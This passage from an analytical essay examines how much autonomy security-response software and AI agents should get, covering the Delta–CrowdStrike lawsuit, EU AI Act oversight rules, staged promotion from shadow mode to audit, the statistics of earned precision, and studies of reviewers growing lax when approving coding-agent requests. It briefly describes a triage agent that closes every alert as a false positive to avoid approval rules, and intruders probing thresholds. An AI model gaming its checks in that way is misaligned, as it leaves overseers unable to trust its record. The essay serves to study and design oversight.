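Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and claims to have lost more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She also allowed a computer trespass claim. Reuters reports that a narrower version of the fraud claim survived, but Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against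 CrowdStrike* reports that the judge dismissed it.

The case hasn't gone to trial. CrowdStrike said in its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 that discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides, was still going on. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any remaining damages to less than $10 million, under 2% of Delta's claimed loss. Judge Ellerbe was unsympathetic to Delta's attempts to get around the contract, remarking that two sophisticated companies could have written different terms.

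A federal court dismissed claims over delayed and cancelled flights from Delta's passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. People outside both companies can therefore be harmed by a decision about security software that they have no say in, which makes it harder to defend leaving that decision entirely to either company.

The trespass claim bears most directly on thresholds. Delta alleges that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. If Delta wins on that point, customers' settings might limit what a vendor is legally authorised to do on their computers. A firm that had excluded its servers from automatic isolation could then have a claim if the vendor isolated them. But Georgia's courts allow a claim to proceed unless it is certain to fail, so the ruling is weak evidence that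 Delta will win.

### Laws and official guidance

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but the oversight duties in Article 14 don't apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start in 2028 for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices.

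Even then, those duties probably won't apply to most security response software. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, but recital 55 of the 2024 text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A recital guides interpretation but isn't binding. The word "solely" could also matter, because a product that detects intruders and also evaluates employees' conduct might count as high-risk under the Act's employment category. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss, so the boundary may become clearer.

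Where Article 14 does apply, people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it, but they don't have to approve every action. The vendor must build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the customer to take. Under Article 26, the customer must then assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act therefore divides oversight between the vendor and the customer, but it doesn't assign the threshold to either.

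British and American guidance takes a similar approach. The UK government's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, from January 2025, asks developers and operators to maintain the means of human oversight, and developers to make outputs easy for the responsible people to assess. In May 2025, Australian, American and British agencies warned in joint guidance on SIEMs and the platforms that run response playbooks that automated response is hard to get right, because the platform must act only on real incidents and must not interfere with normal activity or human responders. This advice is sound, but it doesn't specify how certain the software should be before it acts.

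### Dividing the decision

The vendor is usually better at estimating the basic rule's p, the probability of an attack, and the customer is usually better at estimating its costs, F and M. It therefore makes sense for the vendor to supply a calibrated score, and for a named person at the customer to set the costs, the permitted actions and the threshold that follows from them.

This division still lets the vendor react to a new campaign. When the vendor learns that a program is malicious, it can raise the score of every event that involves that program. The customer's threshold can stay where it is, because isolating a laptop is as disruptive as before.

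The customer and the vendor each have some information that the other needs. Only the customer knows about the weekend server move, which affects p, so the customer needs a way to tell the software about it, such as a temporary rule that sends those logins to an analyst. The vendor knows what a particular group of intruders tends to do next, which affects M. It could provide a typical value of M for each kind of attack, which the customer could adjust.

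Retraining can change how often the software acts even if the threshold stays the same, so customers need notice of updates to the scoring. They also need a record of the software's errors for each type of action and each range of scores, to tell whether the software is still right about 90% of the time when it gives a score of 90%.

Customers would find it hard to compile that record together. CrowdStrike's terms let customers compare products for their own use, but forbid them to stress-test its products or publish performance data about them. If vendors keep such terms, they should at least publish the error records themselves, preferably after an outside check.

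The vendor should also supply a default for customers who never choose a threshold. With the costs used here, a sensible default would let the software isolate ordinary laptops at a fairly low score, provided there is a cap on how many it isolates at once and a phone line for getting them released quickly. The software would need a person's approval before isolating servers or any device whose purpose nobody has recorded.

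One objection is that each side will blame the other. After a missed attack, the vendor can say the threshold was too high, and the customer can say the score was too low. A log of the score, the threshold and the software version would settle some of these disputes. If the attack scored 85% and the customer had set the laptop's threshold at 95%, the customer's choice explains the miss. If the attack scored 2%, the software may have misjudged it, but checking that takes the error record rather than a single case, since about one in 50 events that score 2% should be an attack.

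### A small clinic

A clinic might have 14 computers that a local IT company maintains and a security vendor monitors. The practice manager, who handles everything from rotas to furniture repairs, is the obvious person to set the threshold, but can't be expected to know whether it should be 20% or 40%.

The vendor or the IT company can ask questions the manager can answer, such as what stops if a particular computer goes offline, how long staff can manage on paper, and whom an analyst should call at night. The manager might reply that reception can work on paper for an hour at a cost of about $300, and that the treatment room computer displays a patient's heart trace during procedures. The vendor can turn the first answer into a threshold of about 0.6%, or about 5% if its own analysts are available to review doubtful cases at the costs assumed earlier. The software should not isolate the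 treatment room computer until somebody has phoned the clinic.

The treatment-room question matters legally too. In clauses of its terms that the practice manager is unlikely to have read, CrowdStrike warns that its products aren't designed for uses where a failure could cause death or serious injury, and makes the customer responsible for safe use.

The clinic can't check the vendor's scores, because at two isolations a year it would take 185 years to collect 370. It has to rely on the vendor's records from other customers, ideally other clinics, so most of its choice will be accepting the default and naming a few exceptions. Naming them is still worthwhile, since the exceptions are where the vendor's ignorance is most dangerous. But if the manager's signature also moves all responsibility for the default to the clinic, the clinic can be blamed for a number it had no way to judge. The vendor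 should be responsible for the default it chose, and the clinic for the facts it supplied.

### A large bank

A bank with 40,000 laptops and its own SOC is much better able to check the software's confidence scores. Suppose the software isolates 600 laptops a year, 60 of them with scores between 80% and 90%. If 51 of those 60 were real attacks, the observed rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 92%. The bank can therefore detect serious overconfidence within a year, but not a small error. It can also set separate thresholds for branch computers, traders' laptops and payment servers, and link them to its calendar of planned changes.

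If the bank uses its own AI system to check the vendor's scores, it should find out which model each system runs on. Ghanem points out that two completely separate organisations can have the same blind spots because they license the same model. The bank can test for shared blind spots by giving both systems a set of known attacks and seeing whether they miss the same ones.

The bank's main difficulty is deciding who should set the thresholds. The payments department knows best what an outage would cost, but it would bear all of that cost and only part of the harm if an intruder spread through the rest of the bank. If it bears a fifth of that harm, it would prefer a 95% threshold for isolating a production server, although 80% would be best for the bank. Every department would have a similar reason to protect its own systems from automatic isolation. The departments should therefore estimate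 their outage costs, and one person responsible for the bank as a whole should set the thresholds. An EU bank can't pass this responsibility to its vendor, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, leaves a bank fully responsible for its obligations when it buys technology services.

The bank also has to decide how quickly to accept new scoring from the vendor. It could run each update on last month's alerts to see how many more laptops the software would have isolated, but a new attack may come before the test is finished. A reasonable compromise is to let urgent updates take effect immediately on ordinary laptops, with a cap on isolations, and to keep them off payment servers until the bank has tested them. The vendor would have to respect that setting, which is what Delta alleges CrowdStrike failed to do.

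## Raising and lowering the threshold as evidence builds up

A firm can set the threshold gradually after it installs the software. It can first let the software record what it would have done, then let it act in the clearest cases, and lower the threshold as the record grows. But a small firm collects evidence slowly, and some of that evidence is misleading.

### Four stages for one action

Suppose the action is isolating an ordinary office laptop. The usual progression has four stages.

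| Stage | What happens | What should permit the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | The software records that it would have isolated the laptop, and analysts handle the alert as usual | Analysts who couldn't see the software's verdicts reached the same ones in enough cases |
| Approval | The software asks an analyst before isolating the laptop | Later investigation confirms the requests, reviewers catch planted errors, and releasing a laptop works |
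| Veto | The software isolates the laptop at once, up to a cap, while an analyst watches | Staff notice mistaken isolations and reverse them quickly, at night as well as by day |
| Audit | The software isolates the laptop, and people check a random sample later | This is the last stage, and the permission lasts only while audits find few errors |

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for sharing work between people and AI agents, has a similar progression from shadow to trial to production mode. The evidence it lists for promoting an agent includes agreement with human decisions, how often people override the agent, and whether performance holds up across shifts and teams. The operator sets the numbers required for promotion.

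A shadow record tests the software's verdicts but not its actions. A laptop that the software would have isolated stays connected, so nobody discovers, for example, that the warehouse's label printer depends on it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that maintain online services, recommends basing promotion on authority the system has already exercised, not on how capable the model is. It also recommends replaying past incidents before shadow mode begins. Replay is quick, but an old incident record contains only the evidence collected at the time, and a new agent may need other evidence.

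The firm can change the stage and the threshold separately. It might let the software isolate laptops on its own when the score is above 98%, and keep asking an analyst when the score is between 80% and 98%. The firm can then use the analyst's cases to see whether lowering the threshold to 95% would be safe.

A person should approve each increase in an agent's authority. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a framework in which an agent gains authority one skill at a time, and only with both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would let an agent request more authority but not judge whether its own evidence is good enough.

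Microsoft uses a similar progression to repair faults in its Azure network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that are promoted after sustained good results on measures such as success rate, unnecessary actions and human overrides. Malik, who works on the network, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults alone and act unnecessarily in under 5% of cases. The paper doesn't give the scores or minimum period needed for promotion, so another firm that copies the structure would have to set its own. The results also may not carry over to security response, where attackers try to avoid detection.

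### How many cases are enough

Suppose the software isolates n laptops and later investigation confirms that every one was compromised. If its true precision were only 99%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99ⁿ. That falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 error-free cases are enough to show a precision of at least 99% with 95% confidence. If one isolation was mistaken, the relevant chance is that of seeing at most one error:

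0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

This falls below 5% at 473 cases. (The figure of about 370 in an earlier section came from a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter.)

| Precision to show | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error | Time at two cases a week, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 7 weeks |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 15 weeks |
| 97.5% | 119 | 188 | 14 months |
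| 99% | 299 | 473 | Almost 3 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 29 years |

Waiting three years to automate laptop isolation would not be worth it. With the made-up costs used earlier, isolating a laptop that has a 92% chance of being compromised costs $160 on average, while a perfect review costs $4,630, nearly all of it from the harm attacks do while the laptop awaits review. Sending 299 such laptops to a reviewer would therefore cost about $1.3 million more than isolating them immediately.

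Isolating a laptop without review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 28%. Three correct isolations in a row would technically be enough to show that this threshold is met, but they wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only one model of laptop or occurs only one weekend a year. A sensible firm would therefore probably want a few months of cases and a cap on simultaneous isolations.

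Automatically isolating a production server requires much more evidence. The threshold with a perfect reviewer was 97.5%, and it takes 119 error-free cases to show that the software meets it. If the software proposes isolating one server a month, collecting those cases will take about ten years. The firm would do better to make isolation quick to reverse, which lowers the precision the software has to show.

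A rule that allows no errors will also reject a lot of good software. Software with a true precision of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without an error, and even at 99.9% the chance is 74%. Allowing one error in 473 cases raises the chance for the 99.9% software to 92%. The firm should choose between the two tests in advance. If it plans to stop at 299 after a clean run but continue to 473 after one error, software with a precision of exactly 99% has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of at most 5%.

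These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Forty laptops isolated during one phishing campaign are closer to one case than to 40. To lower the threshold from 95% to 90%, the firm also has to count only cases that scored between 90% and 95%, and know what happened in them. If it has two cases a week and a fifth of them score in that range, it will have about 21 such cases a year.

Updates make the problem worse. If the vendor changes the model every six months, the firm sees 52 cases with each version. Even if the model makes no errors, 52 cases can only show that its precision is at least 94%, so the firm can never show 99% for the current version from its own cases alone.

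### Borrowing evidence from other customers

Firms that see too few cases on their own can pool them, so that 150 firms with two cases a week each collect 300 together. But a figure calculated from the pooled cases applies to a particular firm only if the firms run the same version, grade outcomes the same way, and have similar harmless activity. Errors also have to be independent across firms, and Microsoft's accidental alerts about leaked credentials show how one cause can produce mistakes at many firms on the same day.

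Selection effects may also skew the evidence, because firms that already let the software act alone may be the ones where it worked well in shadow mode. Their record would then look better than that of the next firm to let it act alone.

A firm can combine pooled evidence with its own. Suppose the software's precision at other clinics is 97%, and a new clinic counts their record as 100 cases of its own, 97 right and three wrong. The clinic's first 20 isolations then include five mistakes. Its combined estimate is 112 right out of 120, or 93%, although the precision in its own cases is 75%. If it had counted the pooled record as only ten cases, the estimate would be 82%.

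The right weight depends on how much precision varies between clinics, which the vendor can calculate but the clinic can't. Vendors that publish a precision figure should therefore publish both the average and how much it varies between customers.

*Autonomy Is Earned, Not Installed* (2026), a post by Mitiga, another security vendor, argues that customers should come to trust an agent with one class of decision at a time, based on evidence they collected themselves. This is good advice for harmless activity, since only the clinic's own cases show how the software reacts to its appointment system. It works less well for an attack that hits one firm in 500 each year.

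### What an approval proves

During the approval stage, the easiest figure to collect is the share of requests that analysts approve. Suppose 10% of the software's requests are wrong, and analysts approve every correct request but notice only 13.6% of the wrong ones. They will approve 98.6% of all requests. A firm that promotes software at 98% agreement would then promote this software, although its precision is 90%.

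The 13.6% comes from a test of coding agents, programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers used the company's agent, Claude Code, which asked permission before acting. Once in each session, the test replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers rejected. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the example above, that decline alone would raise agreement from 98.3% to 99.5%, so the software would seem to improve only because reviewers were missing more of its errors.

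An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it would have let through, the testers caught six, so human review added little to the automated check. Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, and its announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocks. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Real users approve 97% of permission requests, which is hard to interpret because most commands are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they still read some of what they are asked to approve.

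The change in reviewers' behavior over a longer period is harder to explain. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. Between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' histories, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months.

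Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, because reviewers who came to approve more also tended to comment less. Their data fit either explanation, though, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. A SOC can find out which explanation applies by investigating a random sample of the approved cases, though few of the 400 reviewers would have had time to do this.

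### From approving to watching

Some people stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

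Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, or in security terms, from in the loop to on the loop. That's a reasonable reading, but many of the interruptions weren't meant to stop something dangerous. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. If turns without approvals last longer, users also have more time to interrupt each one. And people who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

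Careful people may not check everything, either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time.

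Coding agents are a fairly good guide to how approval becomes a habit, because SOC analysts also see many similar requests that are mostly right, but they are a worse guide to how well people supervise once they stop approving each action. A developer chose the task, knows roughly what the result should look like, and can usually restore an earlier version of the code. An analyst watching the software isolate the clerk's laptop didn't start the event and may never have heard of the clerk, and it is the clerk who loses a morning's work. An intruder may also be trying to make the event look harmless. Anthropic warns that many of its strongest findings may not hold outside software development, where Claude Code is mostly used.

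### Cases that produce no evidence

An agent's record can look clean because nobody audited the alerts it closed. Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents* gives the extreme case of a triage agent that calls every alert a false positive. The agent never triggers a rule requiring approval, because closing alerts is within its authority.

Acting early can also prevent evidence from appearing. If the software isolates a laptop two minutes after detection, the intruder may not have time to do anything unmistakable, and an analyst may record the case as "suspicious, cause unknown". With 90 confirmed attacks, four confirmed mistakes and six unknowns, precision is between 90%, if all the unknowns were mistakes, and 96%, if they were all attacks. The firm should report both figures and use the lower one when deciding on promotions.

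The 299-case calculation also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, but intruders adapt to the software. A year of correct isolations is not evidence that the software will be precise when someone deliberately provokes it, as Enriquez did.

The record also contains little evidence about intruders who stay just below the closing threshold. If the software isolates laptops at 90% and closes alerts that score below 5%, an intruder whose activity stays at 4% won't appear in the record. The audit sample should therefore include extra cases from just below the closing threshold, and the firm should pay testers to try to keep their scores under it. If the share of real attacks in that range rises, someone may have learned where the threshold is.

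### A formula for trusted autonomy

In their framework for SOCs, Mohsin and colleagues express the idea of earned autonomy as a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is the system's autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much complexity and risk count. Trust has its own formula:

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

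E stands for how well the AI explains itself, P for its past performance and U for its uncertainty, and the three weights add up to 1. If the result is between 0.4 and 0.6, a person approves important actions. Between 0.7 and 0.8, the AI carries out defined tasks alone and involves analysts in exceptional cases. Between 0.9 and 1.0, it needs very little oversight.

The paper gives no values for the weights, so suppose they are equal within each formula. For disabling the clerk's account, let C = 0.4, R = 0.6, E = 0.8, P = 0.9 and U = 0.3. Trust is then 0.8, and

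A = 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6)(1 − 0.8) = 0.9

The software may disable the account with very little oversight, which is defensible for an ordinary user.

With the same trust score of 0.8, the software doesn't need approval even for the most complex and risky action possible. If shutting down a bank's payment system has C and R both at 1, autonomy falls only to 0.8. This is because when λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1, A can never be lower than T, whatever the action.

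The formula also gives odd results at other extremes. If complexity and risk are both zero, autonomy is 1 even when trust in the software is zero. The paper also allows both λ weights to be 1, which gives the most complex and riskiest task an autonomy of −1 when trust is zero. A result of 0.85 doesn't belong to any of the paper's levels.

So the formula is useful for summarizing whether each factor should raise or lower the result, but not for setting permissions. A firm using it would need a separate rule requiring approval for severe or irreversible actions, however high the trust score.

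Measuring T is the harder problem. Mohsin and colleagues define trust as an analyst's confidence in the AI, which is a feeling, but a firm can measure one of its three components, the AI's performance history. Adding the three components together can give a less reliable agent more autonomy because its explanations are more persuasive. Suppose one agent is right 95% of the time but explains itself badly (E = 0.3), while another is right 60% of the time and explains itself perfectly (E = 1). With U at 0.3 for both, the first has a trust score of 0.65 and the second 0.77.

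Mohsin and colleagues tested the framework in cyber wargames on a simulated port, with a language-model assistant called CyberAlly. The analysts checked all its suggestions at first. Later they let it isolate machines and block addresses by itself, and occasionally reversed a mistaken block. The average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%. But the paper describes misclassifications only as "rare" and reports neither a count nor a value of T, so readers can't check whether the analysts' growing trust was justified.

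It would be simpler to treat the two kinds of trust separately. The measured error rate should determine what the software may do, regardless of how much the analysts trust it. Their trust is still worth knowing about, because analysts who trust the software more than its record justifies will skim its requests, and those who trust it less will repeat its work.

### Withdrawing autonomy

Zeltser's matrix puts the conditions for withdrawing autonomy and the expiry date under "reevaluation trigger". In the shorter version for SANS, Zeltser gives two example conditions for an agent that removes phishing emails: it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter, or its model or version changes significantly.

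Revoking the software's permission after a set number of mistakes works well for rare actions. If the software isolates 26 laptops a quarter with 99% precision, it has a 3% chance of making two or more mistakes. If its precision drops to 90%, the chance is 75%. A limit of two mistakes would be useless for an agent that removes 10,000 emails a quarter, because even at 99.9% precision it would make about ten mistakes and lose its permission every quarter. A busy agent needs a limit on its error rate, or a higher count.

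One serious mistake should be enough to suspend the software's permission to act automatically. If it isolates a computer beside a patient, the clinic should stop automatic isolation until it knows why, even if the previous 500 isolations were correct. If the cause is narrow, such as a missing label on one computer, the clinic can fix it and restore the permission the same day.

A change of model or data is a reason to revisit the decision before anything goes wrong. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning to shadow mode when the data available to the system changes, until replay and limited live trials have re-established the evidence. This may be excessive for a minor update. A firm could first replay its last 100 cases and review any on which the old and new versions disagree. If the versions agree on every case, it might leave automatic laptop isolation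 on, with a tighter cap for a few weeks.

Gradual drift in calibration calls for a milder response than returning to approving everything. Suppose 50 recent cases scored about 90%. If the scores were accurate, around five of those cases should have been harmless, and ten or more would be harmless only about 2% of the time. Finding ten or more is therefore a good reason to raise the threshold or recalibrate the scores.

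Some of these changes can be automatic. In *The Digital Apprentice*, software loses autonomy when the quality of its work falls. Malik describes circuit breakers that reduce an agent's autonomy on one kind of incident if it fails too often, and can return the whole system to only giving advice if failures rise everywhere. Acting quickly makes sense because a faulty agent may do a lot of damage before the next review meeting.

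Demotion also creates a risk in security that it may not create in network repair. An intruder could deliberately provoke a few mistaken isolations, wait for the software to lose its permission to act alone, and then attack while every containment needs approval. An automatic demotion should therefore trigger an immediate alert to an analyst and apply only to the type of action that went wrong.

The expiry date guards against changes that nobody noticed, such as the departure of the manager who agreed to answer for the software's mistakes. When the date passes, the software should go back to asking for approval. A warning should go out some weeks before, so that a forgotten renewal doesn't leave laptops unprotected. Many firms would have nothing to renew. Zeltser cites a SANS survey in which 39% of organisations said their use of generative AI for security was informal, with no policy.
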